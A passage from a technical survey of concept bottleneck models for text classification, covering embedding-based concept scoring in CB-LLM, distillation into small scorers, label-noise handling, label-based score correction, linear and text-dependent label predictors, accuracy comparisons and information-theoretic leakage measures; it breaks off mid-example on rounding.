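### Comparing embeddings

Sun and colleagues scored texts for CB-LLM without asking any questions. They used a sentence embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the embedding of the text and $\mathcal{E}(c_j)$ that of the $j$-th concept, such as "Overpriced", then the concept scores are

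$$S_c(x) = \left[\mathcal{E}(c_1)\cdot\mathcal{E}(x),\ \ldots,\ \mathcal{E}(c_k)\cdot\mathcal{E}(x)\right]^\top.$$

The dot product multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, (0.8, 0.6) for a review and (0.6, 0.8) for "Overpriced", the score would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

Similarity depends heavily on the subject of a text and much less on the claim made about it. "The bill was outrageous" and "the bill was not outrageous" are both about the price of a meal, so both can score as similar to "Overpriced", though only the first means the meal was overpriced. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the way embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, since a statement and its denial tend to appear in the same contexts.

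*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested several embedding models, including all-mpnet-base-v2, which CB-LLM uses. The test measured whether each model rated a sentence as closer to its paraphrase than to a negated version of itself. CB-LLM's embedding model did so 71.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder test that combined negation with antonyms and offered three candidates, it scored 31.3%, slightly worse than guessing. An embedding model built on a language model with seven billion parameters scored 81.8% on the harder test, so part of the weakness comes from the choice of model.

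The scores also have no natural zero. For pairs of sentences that people rated as almost unrelated, most of the models Cao tested gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8. A score of 0.4 for "Overpriced" could therefore come from a mild complaint, a compliment on the prices or a review that never mentions them. The question-based method also gives several answers a score of 0, but it separates praise from complaint.

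### What the scores cost

Embeddings require much less computation than asking a language model about each concept. DBpedia has 560,000 training texts and CB-LLM has 476 concepts for it, so asking about one concept in one text at a time would take 266,560,000 calls to a language model. An embedding model processes each text and each concept once, 560,476 runs in all, and the multiplications that follow take very little computation. The whole job took Sun and colleagues about 1.6 hours. When they used Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, to label texts instead, it took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 of them. At that rate, all 560,000 would have taken more than six months.

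This comparison depends heavily on the number of concepts. With 12 concepts, the same texts would need 6.7 million calls. A prompt can also hold several questions, and putting all 12 in one prompt would reduce this to one call per text. The number of calls is therefore mainly a problem for long concept sets. However, more calls are needed after training, because the language model has to answer the questions for every new text.

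### Training a small model to copy the answers

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) names two weaknesses of question-based scoring, which requires many calls to a language model and relies on that model to answer accurately. To address the first weakness, the paper suggests distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the larger one's answers. Ludan and colleagues suggest the same for their system.

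Urrutia, Buc and Barriere (2023), in *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction*, give a worked case. One of their tasks was to decide whether a scientific abstract belonged in a review of research on farming and climate change. They proceeded as follows:

1. **Write questions.** ChatGPT read 21 training abstracts and wrote five yes-or-no questions for each. The researchers merged these by hand into 13 general ones.
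2. **Answer some of them.** ChatGPT answered the 13 questions for 10% of the training abstracts.
3. **Train the small model.** BERT, a language model about a thousand times smaller, learned to predict ChatGPT's answer from the abstract and the question together.
4. **Score everything.** BERT then answered the questions for every abstract, with one number for "yes" and another for "no".

Because BERT reads the question as ordinary words, it can also answer questions that were not in its training. Urrutia and colleagues used this to go from 13 questions to 109 without any more calls to ChatGPT, then dropped the questions that didn't help the prediction. In a second task, spotting incoherent answers to maths questions, they added BERT's answers to a decision tree that already used features written by experts, which raised its F1 score from 73.8% to 78.1%. BERT's answers evidently contained useful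 information, but this doesn't establish that it answered the questions correctly.

In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a small model to answer a fixed set of questions. An embedding model processes the text once, and a separate small network for each question turns the embedding into a yes or a no. Sun, Huang and colleagues estimated that answering 10,000 questions about 8.8 million texts with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, would cost $244,551 at 2024 prices, even with 20 questions in each prompt. They estimated that their scorer would cost $41, after $31 for the training answers.

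The scorer reproduced 96% of the language model's answers, but the questions were meant to have the answer "yes" for only a small group of texts. A scorer that always answered "no" would therefore also agree with the language model much of the time.

A distilled scorer can still improve on raw similarity, even when it starts from an embedding. Cao found that giving more weight to some of the numbers in an embedding made it better at telling a paraphrase from a negation. With 200 training examples, the score of CB-LLM's embedding model on the harder test rose from 32.1% to 45.2%. The embedding therefore contains some information about negation that the plain dot product uses poorly. A network trained on the question "Does the diner complain about the price?" can learn which numbers matter for answering it.

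Distillation can't correct the larger model's mistakes. If ChatGPT answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of texts and the small model copies 96% of its answers, the small model will be correct for between 76% and 84% of texts. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) makes disagreements between the two models easier to trace by training a separate predictor for each concept, so researchers can retrain the one responsible, but it still treats the larger model's answers as the standard. More generally, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no systematic way to check whether a model has learned its concepts as intended.

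### Learning from labels that are partly wrong

C3M is also a form of distillation, since a smaller language model such as BERT learns to predict concept labels that came partly from ChatGPT. For restaurants, Tan and colleagues had 1,755 training reviews that people had labelled for four concepts. They added 2,000 Yelp reviews labelled by ChatGPT, which also labelled all the reviews for the six new concepts.

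Simply adding the new data did harm. BERT's accuracy on the concepts was 93.7% with the human-labelled data alone and 89.6% with everything. Tan and colleagues argue that this kind of training is too trusting, because it treats ChatGPT's labels like human ones. Their solution adapts a technique called MixUp, which trains a model on blends of two examples. For reviews $i$ and $j$, the blend is

$$\hat z = \hat\lambda z_i + (1-\hat\lambda) z_j, \qquad \hat c = \hat\lambda c_i + (1-\hat\lambda) c_j, \qquad \hat y = \hat\lambda y_i + (1-\hat\lambda) y_j,$$

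where $z$ is the language model's internal representation of a review, $c$ its concept labels and $y$ its rating. The weight $\hat\lambda$ is random but never below 0.5, so review $i$ always makes up at least half of the blend. Review $j$ is a random choice from the combined data.

Suppose a person labelled the food in one review as positive, and ChatGPT wrongly labelled the food in another as negative. If the first review has a weight of 0.8, the model's target for the blend of the two is 80% positive and 20% negative, so the mistake has only a small effect. When the mislabelled review has the larger weight, the other review still dilutes the error. The model also has less chance to memorise individual wrong labels, because they mostly appear in changing combinations.

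With mixing, BERT's concept accuracy on restaurant reviews rose to 94.4%. Tan and colleagues found that training worked best when the ChatGPT-labelled reviews had a weight of 1 in the loss, the same as the human-labelled ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from the mixing itself rather than from giving the human labels more weight.

The comparison with and without mixing is fair, but the 94.4% is hard to compare with the original 93.7%, which covers four concepts instead of ten. On film reviews, concept accuracy rose from 80.2% with 100 hand-labelled training reviews to 92.6% with another 1,000 labelled by ChatGPT, and to 94.9% with mixing. But ChatGPT labelled 1,000 of the test reviews in the enlarged film data, and people labelled only 50. The 94.9% therefore appears to measure mostly agreement with ChatGPT, which agreed with people on only 60.5% to 73.0% of film labels.

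More recent methods handle wrong labels by changing how the model is trained. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that wrong labels cut a model's performance by 25% in some cases, and proposed a training loss that is less sensitive to them. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how uncertain each of the language model's labels is and use this in training. That would suit a concept set in which ChatGPT labels service well and noise poorly.

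### Correcting scores with the answer

CB-LLM has no human concept labels to learn from, but every training text has a class label, and Sun and colleagues use it to correct the embedding scores. They call this step Automatic Concept Correction. It relies on the fact that ChatGPT proposed the concepts class by class, so each concept belongs to one class. If $s_i$ is the embedding score of concept $i$ for a training text, the corrected score is

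$$s_i' = \begin{cases} \max(s_i,\, 0) & \text{for concepts of the text's true class,}\\ 0 & \text{for concepts of every other class.}\end{cases}$$

A concept keeps its score only if the score is positive and the concept belongs to the text's true class. All other scores become zero, regardless of the text's content.

Take two invented reviews. Review A is negative: "The pasta was delicious, but the waiter was rude and the bill was absurd." Review B is positive: "A little overpriced, but the pasta was delicious and the waiter was lovely." Suppose each class has two concepts, and the embedding model gives these scores:

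| Concept | Class | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious food | positive | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Friendly staff | positive | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rude staff | negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Overpriced | negative | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The correction removes two wrong scores, review A's for friendly staff and review B's for rude staff. It also removes two correct ones, because A did praise the pasta and B did complain about the price.

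The corrected scores also reveal the label, since a review is negative if only the negative concepts score above zero. The concept layer trains on these scores as targets, so it is partly trained as a classifier. To produce similar scores for a new, unlabeled review, the model has to infer the class from the text and suppress the concepts of the other class.

A rough calculation shows how much the correction rewards a concept layer for recognising only the class. Suppose such a layer gives review A the scores 0, 0, 1, 1. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, is 0.69 between these scores and A's original ones, and 0.99 after the correction. The exact values depend on the invented numbers, and Sun and colleagues train with a variant of this measure. But under ordinary cosine similarity, setting the other class's scores to zero can only bring the target closer to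 an output that encodes only the class. With more classes, the label determines more of the target. DBpedia has 14 classes with 34 concepts each, so the label alone sets 442 of the 476 targets to zero for every text.

This is an argument from the formula, not an experimental result. If it is right, the explanations for mixed reviews should be one-sided. A model trained this way would tend to score "Delicious food" near zero for a review by a diner who loved the pasta and hated everything else, because no negative review in training had delicious food. CEBaB could be used to test this directly, since it includes human food labels for reviews with low ratings.

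Sun and colleagues say the correction improves the quality of the scores, citing the higher accuracy that follows. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, an earlier version of their work, also credits the correction with narrowing the gap to black-box models. Higher accuracy is weak evidence of better scores, because a concept layer that had only become a better classifier would also produce it.

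Labels can help correct concept scores because embeddings are poor at telling "overpriced" from "not overpriced", and a happy customer who mentions the price is probably not complaining about it. There is a precedent in the bird data of Koh and colleagues, where a majority vote gave every crow the same attributes. But nearly all crows have black wings, whereas many negative reviews praise the food. The correction is therefore easier to justify for topics than for opinions, since an encyclopedia entry about a ship, for example, should score zero on an artist's date of birth.

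Even for topics, the correction can't fix mistakes within a class. "No valet service" is a negative concept, so the correction keeps its score in an angry review of a haircut.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) warns of a related problem in image models, where the label predictor can use concept scores as stand-ins for the class. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises CB-LLM on other grounds, including its reliance on an outside language model for its concepts. Some leakage tests would not detect the problem in CB-LLM. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as information about the target that the concept labels don't contain. CB-LLM's corrected labels already contain the target, so its concept layer could work largely as a classifier and still count as free of leakage by that definition.

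## How concept scores become a prediction, and what accuracy it costs

The restaurant model multiplies each of its three scores by a weight and adds the results to get a star rating. Most concept bottlenecks for text work this way, because a complicated label predictor would add a second black box after the one that produces the scores. But a weighted sum can't express every relation between concepts and labels, so it will probably lose some accuracy. Several papers report almost no loss, though that result depends heavily on what they compare the bottleneck with.

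### The sparse linear layer

To choose between classes instead of predicting a number, the label predictor has a separate set of weights for each class. If $s_j$ is the score of concept $j$, then class $i$ gets the total

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\, s_j,$$

and the model picks the class with the highest total. In CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues find the weights by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_{CE}(W s_n + b,\ y_n) + \lambda\left(\alpha \lVert W\rVert_1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2\right).$$

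The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the right class a low probability. The second is the elastic-net penalty, which increases the loss for every nonzero weight. It combines the sum of the weights' absolute values, $\lVert W\rVert_1$, with the sum of their squares, $\lVert W\rVert_2^2$. Sun and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0007 and $\alpha$ to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the absolute values.

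The penalty on absolute size makes the layer sparse, with many weights exactly zero. A weight of 1 has to lower the average training loss by about 0.0007 to offset this penalty, and a concept that helps less than that gets no weight. The penalty on squares does little to push small weights to zero, because their squares are already tiny. It is also lower when weight is split between concepts. If two concepts have identical scores, a weight of 1.2 on one of them has the same total absolute size as 0.6 on each, but the split halves the sum of squares. The combined penalty therefore doesn't reliably remove duplicate concepts.

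Sparsity lowered CB-LLM's accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on four datasets, with GPT-2 as the underlying language model. The loss was close to zero when Sun and colleagues trained the concept scores on targets corrected with the class label. This fits the suspicion that the corrected scores already separate the classes, since a few weights would then be enough to predict the class.

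### Weights and contributions

A concept's contribution to a class is its weight times its score, $W_{ij}s_j$. In the restaurant example, service contributes −0.8. The contributions and the base value add up exactly to the model's output. This is an advantage over most explanations of black-box models, which only approximate the calculation.

The weights are the global explanation, and the contributions are the local one. A concept can matter a lot in one and hardly at all in the other. For example, "food poisoning" might have the largest weight in the model but contribute nothing to 199 out of 200 reviews. Weights are also comparable only if the scores have similar ranges, because a weight of 5 on a score that never exceeds 0.1 can add at most 0.5. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* therefore rescales all scores to the same average and spread before fitting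 the layer.

With several classes, a concept affects the prediction only if it adds more to some classes' scores than to others. If "long wait" adds 0.7 to both the negative and the positive class, it has no effect on the choice between them, although a list of contributions to the negative class would include it as a reason.

Negative scores are also a problem in CB-LLM because their meaning is ambiguous, so the model sets them to zero. Otherwise, a score of −0.5 for "Overpriced" times a weight of −2 for the positive class would contribute +1, and the explanation would list "Overpriced" as a reason for a positive prediction. With no negative scores, the sign of a contribution always matches the sign of the weight, and a concept with a score of zero drops out of the explanation. The −1 in the restaurant model doesn't cause this problem because it always means a complaint.

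A prediction that depends on many small weights is hard to interpret, even when each weight is correct. Suppose users see only the top five concepts, which contribute 0.3 each, and another hundred contribute 0.02 each. The five concepts add up to 1.5 and the other hundred add up to 2.0, so the explanation is accurate about the concepts it lists but leaves out more than half of the prediction.

### When one concept changes the meaning of another

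A linear sum gives each concept the same effect whatever the other scores are. Earlier, a freezing room was a complaint about a restaurant but praise for an ice hotel. Suppose a model has two concepts, "cold room" and "ice hotel", each scored 1 if it applies and 0 if not:

| Cold room | Ice hotel | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | good |
| 1 | 0 | bad |
| 0 | 1 | bad (the walls are melting) |
| 1 | 1 | good |

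A total above zero means "good". The first row requires $b > 0$ and the last requires $b + w_1 + w_2 > 0$, so $2b + w_1 + w_2$ must be positive. The middle rows require $b + w_1 < 0$ and $b + w_2 < 0$, so the same quantity must be negative. No weights satisfy both, and the best linear model gets three rows right. The two concepts determine the label completely, but a linear model can't represent the rule, so more training data wouldn't help.

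*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) uses the same logical pattern to show why a model may rely on its side channel even when its concepts are complete. The side channel can pass on combinations such as "cold and not an ice hotel", which the sum can't form from the separate concepts. In the paper's experiment on adding two handwritten digits, models with a linear label predictor were accurate only when they relied on the side channel.

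One remedy is to use a concept that can be interpreted without a second one, such as "colder than the guest wanted", which a language model can judge from the review. But the interaction between cold and ice hotels then takes place inside the language model, where nobody can inspect it. The other remedies change the label predictor.

### Weights that depend on the text

In a review of a drug, a complaint about side effects usually goes with dissatisfaction, but it matters less if the patient adds that most other drugs cause them too. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, built a model called LICEM that can lower the weight for that one review. Its prediction for class $i$ is

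$$\hat y_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}(x)\, s_j + b_i(x)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns totals into probabilities. The difference from the ordinary layer is the $(x)$: the weights and the base value depend on the text. For each concept, LICEM computes an embedding from the text as well as a score, and a small neural network turns the embedding into weights. The weight on "cold room" could therefore be negative for a restaurant and positive for an ice hotel.

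The user still gets a short sum for each text, but a single set of weights no longer describes the whole model. The explanation also doesn't show why a weight is small, because the weight comes from unnamed numbers.

Those unnamed numbers can carry much of the information needed to predict the label. In one test, LICEM had to sort user requests into 151 categories with only four concepts, among them "action request" and "intent-specific keywords". When a language model answers yes or no for each concept, there are 16 possible combinations, so a fixed rule can produce at most 16 of the 151 labels. The ordinary linear layer got 12.4% right and LICEM 76.9%, against 85.1% for a black-box model. On banking queries in 77 categories, also with four concepts, the linear layer got 7.9%, LICEM 89.3% and the black-box model 91.8%. Most of LICEM's information about the request must have reached the label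 through the weights and base values, and a reader who sees "intent-specific keywords" credited in an explanation can't tell from it which keywords they were.

De Santis and colleagues argue that LICEM relies on its concept scores, because changing them strongly shifts its predictions on three other datasets. This is good evidence that the scores matter there, but the weights could matter too. Debot and Marra distinguish between whether people can read the function that produces the label and whether they can read everything that goes into it. LICEM's function is a plain sum, but they still count LICEM among models with a side channel. They propose replacing the side channel with something that doesn't depend on the input, then measuring what share of predictions stay the same. For LICEM on the 151 categories, that share would probably be small.

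### Trees and programs made of prompts

A decision tree tests one concept at a time, such as whether the hotel is an ice hotel and, if so, whether the room is cold. Those two tests are enough for the table above, and anyone can follow the path to the answer. However, the tree gives no single measure of how much each concept matters, since food may decide the rating on one branch and never be tested on another. Each test also divides the training texts, so a branch soon has too few left to learn from many weak concepts. XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many trees, handles this better, but nobody can follow how the combined trees reach a prediction.

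De Santis and colleagues compared these predictors on CEBaB by classifying reviews as positive, neutral or negative. In one setting, a layer trained on human concept labels supplied the scores. In the other, the language model Mixtral answered yes or no for each of the four concepts.

| Label predictor | Scores from a trained layer | Scores from Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| Decision tree | 77.2% | 84.0% |
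| XGBoost | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Neural network | 78.4% | 82.7% |
| LICEM | 89.9% | 89.6% |

The linear predictor looks poor with the trained layer's scores, but it does as well as the neural network with Mixtral's scores, which matched the human labels better. So for restaurant reviews, better scores helped more than a more flexible predictor.

In the second column, the decision tree's 84.0% is a rough limit on the accuracy possible from the four yes-or-no answers alone, because a tree can represent any rule over them. LICEM's further 5.6 points probably came from information that those answers don't contain.

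Another design replaces the tree's questions with prompts. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) builds programs that only prompt a language model about the input and branch on its answer. Training starts with one step, whose prompt is a rule that a language model writes to summarise labelled examples. The system then divides the examples by answer, picks the branch with the most errors, and writes a new rule for the examples there. Most finished programs reach an answer within three steps. On nine text tasks, six of which involve distinguishing similar birds by their written descriptions, the programs averaged 77.3% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the best method that optimises a single prompt.

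A rule written in words can express conditions that would be awkward to express as weights. But the language model receives the whole text at every step, including the last, and no layer of scores limits what it can use. A reader can see the model's instructions in the program but has to trust that the model followed them.

### Accuracy with 250 examples and with half a million

For most datasets, Ludan and colleagues used about 250 examples to train their Text Bottleneck Model and about 250 to test it. The table compares its 2023 accuracy with that of fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 with up to ten examples in its prompt, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

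| Task | Text Bottleneck | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (average of three) | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Other tasks (average of six) | 0.745 | 0.823 | 0.765 | 0.718 |
| – fake news | 0.755 | 0.950 | 0.842 | 0.846 |
| – patent topics | 0.464 | 0.604 | 0.474 | 0.488 |
| – whether one sentence follows from another | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.512 |

The sentiment result is a tie. With 250 test texts and an accuracy near 0.9, chance alone can move a result by up to about four percentage points either way. The gap on fake news is much too large to be due to chance.

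Ludan and colleagues suspect that the linear sum is partly to blame, since whether a claim is true can depend on when someone made it, just as the effect of the cold room depends on the hotel. This is plausible, but GPT-4 also scored the fake-news concepts poorly, and the accuracy figures can't separate the two causes. Training a decision tree on the same scores would help separate them, because a large gain in accuracy would suggest that the sum was a cause.

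GPT-4 is the most informative comparison because it also produced the bottleneck's concept scores. On patents, GPT-4 did no better than the bottleneck, so the bottleneck's 14-point deficit against the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 probably comes from fine-tuning. On fake news, the bottleneck scored about nine points lower than GPT-4, and fine-tuning may account for the other eleven points of its deficit against GPT-3.5.

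The bottleneck did as well as GPT-4 at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, even though this requires comparing the two. A linear sum of separate facts about each sentence could hardly achieve this. Presumably GPT-4 made the comparison itself when it scored at least one of the concepts, which is close to predicting the label.

CB-LLM was a test on a much larger scale, with 560,000 training texts for each of its two largest datasets. These are Sun and colleagues' results with RoBERTa, a language model of BERT's type:

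| Model | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.946 | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.992 |
| CB-LLM, corrected targets | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.993 |
| CB-LLM, uncorrected | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Concepts labelled by Llama 3 | 0.927 | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.984 |

With corrected targets, the bottleneck does not appear to reduce accuracy. Without them, accuracy falls by between one and five points, and the error rate on Yelp triples, from 2.2% to 6.9%. Because the corrected targets reveal the class label, the uncorrected results are the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by predicting from concepts scored by their meaning.

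Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected version clearly beats the one with Llama 3's labels, which is true with GPT-2 as the underlying model. With RoBERTa, however, the Llama version does better on three of the four datasets, even though it had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. Asking about each concept seems to produce more useful scores than measuring similarity, at least where asking is practical.

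### Is readability free?

In 2025, Bhan and colleagues compared C3M, CB-LLM and their own CT-CBM on equal terms. On news, encyclopedia entries, legal clauses and film genres, all three came within about three points of the black-box model, and sometimes beat it. The exception was medical abstracts, where the black-box model reached 62.7% with BERT and the best bottleneck reached 57.9%. Using the larger DeBERTa narrowed the gap, with 62.6% for the black-box model and 60.0% for the best bottleneck.

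A concept bottleneck model may outperform its black-box baseline only because the baseline is weak. Using the language model Gemma 2, CB-LLM scored 98.6% on Yelp, while the black-box model scored 96.3%. But a black-box model using the older RoBERTa scored 97.8%, which suggests that the Gemma baseline was poorly trained rather than that concepts improved the prediction.

The choice of baseline matters just as much in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten yes-or-no questions, answered them for 500 examples per dataset, and revised them in response to errors. A linear classifier then predicted the label from the answers.

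| Task | Word frequencies | Ten features | Haiku asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions in comments | 31.3% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 62.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The features beat Haiku on average, 63.8% to 59.7%, but only because of the credit task, which consists of figures from credit reports written out as text. Haiku called about four in five applicants risky. On the two tasks that started as text, Haiku does better on average. On news, the ten features barely beat a linear model trained on word frequencies, which is also readable and needs no language model. Butler and colleagues didn't include a fine-tuned model, so their results give little evidence of how much accuracy the features lose compared with the best black-box model.

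High accuracy also becomes easier to get as the concept layer grows. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that with a large enough layer, a linear classifier can come close to the original prediction even with random features. High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore weak evidence that their names mean anything. A fair comparison has each model use the same number of concepts, for example by adjusting $\lambda$ until each has the same number of non-zero weights. *AnyBottle* (2026) keeps only the concepts needed to account for a black-box model's behaviour.

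*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses a black-box model, as a teacher for the label predictor. This narrows the accuracy gap for images without adding a side channel.

Concepts that restate the label can completely hide the loss of accuracy. Most of the Text Bottleneck Model's advantage over GPT-4 on sentiment comes from one dataset, poems, where it scored 0.800 and GPT-4 scored 0.628. The two models score about the same on the other two datasets. Human judges also found the concepts for poems to be the most faulty of those they checked, and some of these concepts restated the label. Training on 250 poems may explain part of the advantage, but deleting the concepts that restate the label and refitting the model would show how much of the advantage remains without them.

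For sentiment and broad topics, a good bottleneck probably lowers accuracy by zero to five points. The loss is larger for specialised subjects, and for tasks like fake news detection where the concepts are hard to score or depend on one another.

A small loss in accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the concept scores are right. *Clarity* (2026) found that the most accurate of its image models activated many concepts that didn't match the human annotations, while the model with the best explanations used fewer and got more of them right. Bhan and colleagues found a similar problem in text. On DBpedia with DeBERTa, CB-LLM predicted 99.4% of the labels correctly, the same as the black-box model, but its F1 score for detecting the concepts was only 42.1%. That F1 score may be partly unfair to CB-LLM, because they had to convert its graded scores to yes or no. CT-CBM reached a concept F1 score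 of 99.3% with almost the same accuracy on the labels.

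## Leakage: when concept scores carry more than their names say

Some bottleneck models lose almost no accuracy because their concepts suit the task, while others do so because of leakage, where the concept scores carry information that the concepts' names don't describe. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training, the model can learn to encode this information in its score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

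### One bit of leakage

Take a set of restaurant reviews that all complain about the service, and suppose that half have one star and half have two. The concept "complains about the service" is true of every review in the set, so it can't separate the two groups. The scores can:

| | True concept | Soft score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star reviews | yes | 0.9 | yes |
| Two-star reviews | yes | 0.7 | yes |
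| Information about the stars | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last row uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, $H(y) = -\sum p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, measures how uncertain the label is before anything else is known. With two equally likely ratings, it is one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Mutual information, $I(a;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid a)$, measures how much knowing $a$ reduces that uncertainty. The soft score removes all of it, even though the true concept removes none.

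Task leakage is the difference between the two. Write $u(a) = I(a;y)/H(y)$ for the share of the uncertainty about the label that $a$ removes. If $c_i$ is the true value of a concept and $\hat c_i$ is the model's score for it, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines the concepts-task leakage score as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\{0,\ u(\hat c_i) - u(c_i)\}.$$

Here the CTL is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value. Usually the true concept carries some information about the label, and the formula subtracts that part. Suppose a diner is unhappy if the food or the service is bad, and each is bad half of the time, independently of the other. The entropy of "unhappy" is then 0.81 bits, and knowing whether the service was bad legitimately provides 0.31 of those bits. A service score that completely revealed the label would have a CTL of 1 − 0.31/0.81, or about 0.62.

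Concept accuracy doesn't detect this leakage. In the table, both scores are above 0.5 for reviews that do complain, so the model is right about the concept every time. The same paper compares two models trained on synthetic data, with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and label accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. When the researchers replaced all the scores with the true concept values, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on those values, while the other fell 30 percentage points short.

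In the service example, the linear rule that fits the reviews is 5.5 − 5 × score. Suppose a user confirms that a two-star review complains about the service and sets its score to 1. The prediction drops from 2 stars to 0.5, although the user only confirmed what the model already had right.

The scores of 0.9 and 0.7 count as leakage under the definition because the concept is a yes or a no, even if they reflect how bad the service was. If annotators had rated the severity of each complaint, the same scores might carry no extra information. Measured leakage therefore depends on how annotators recorded the concept as well as on the model. It also depends on their mistakes, which usually weaken the link between concept and label, so a model that identifies the concept more accurately than the annotators did can appear to leak.

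### Leakage between concepts

A score can also carry information about a different concept. To compare how closely two scores are related with how closely the true concepts are, let $r(a,b) = I(a;b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for identical ones. The inter-concept leakage score is then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\ r(\hat c_i,\hat c_j) - r(c_i,c_j)\}.$$

The subtraction matters because some concepts really do go together, and a restaurant with rude waiters may well have poor food too.

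In the earlier example, the diner is unhappy if either the food or the service is bad. If the model's "service" score just copies its correct food score, the CTL for service is zero, because food predicts unhappiness exactly as well as service does. But the ICL is 1, because the two scores are identical while the true concepts are unrelated. Someone who measured only task leakage would therefore find no problem with this model.

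Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, treat the concept layer as a whole. They measure

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

which is what the scores add about the label for someone who already has all the true concept values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had proposed the same definition. To estimate it, one trains two classifiers, one on the true concepts alone and one on the true concepts plus the scores, and compares their errors. On synthetic data with controlled leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should. Some came out negative, though, which is impossible for the real quantity, so small values deserve little trust.

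Under this definition, leakage can't exceed $I(y;x\mid c)$, because the scores come from the text and can't add more about the label than the text does. A concept set is complete only if this same quantity is near zero. Leakage can therefore only supply information about the label that the concepts miss, and it is zero if the concepts already determine the label.

Accuracy gives a cruder measure. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best possible from the true concepts. In the one-bit example, the model reaches 100%, while the best possible from the true concepts is 50%. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the label and checks whether their learned versions predict the label better than the true ones do. In its illustration, a model that predicts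 whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Researchers seem to be settling on CTL, since both *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) and *CBM-Bench* (2026) use it.

### Early findings

Two groups documented the problem in 2021, a year after Koh and colleagues introduced the design. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a score, and found that a concept score can be accurate without relying only on the concept's own features. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that label predictors can use information in soft scores about the label or other concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) adds that, in work from 2021, joint training caused heavy leakage even when researchers had decorrelated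 the concepts.

According to Makonnen and colleagues, Mahinpei and colleagues also found that hard scores leak, though less than soft ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* argues instead that hard models can't leak if the encoder never sees the label, because rounding removes any information hidden in the decimals. That paper's own hard models had CTL and ICL scores close to zero, but its reasoning has a gap when applied to text.

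### What rounding leaves in place

Rounding works in the one-bit example because the model answers correctly and the extra information is only in the decimals. It doesn't help when the model bases the answer itself on something other than the concept. Suppose a language model has to say whether each of 100 reviews complains about the service. Eighty discuss the service, and the model classifies those correctly. Of the other 20, which never mention it, ten are furious one-star reviews and ten are delighted five-star reviews. The model answers "yes" for the furious ones because they sound as if the reviewer disliked everything.

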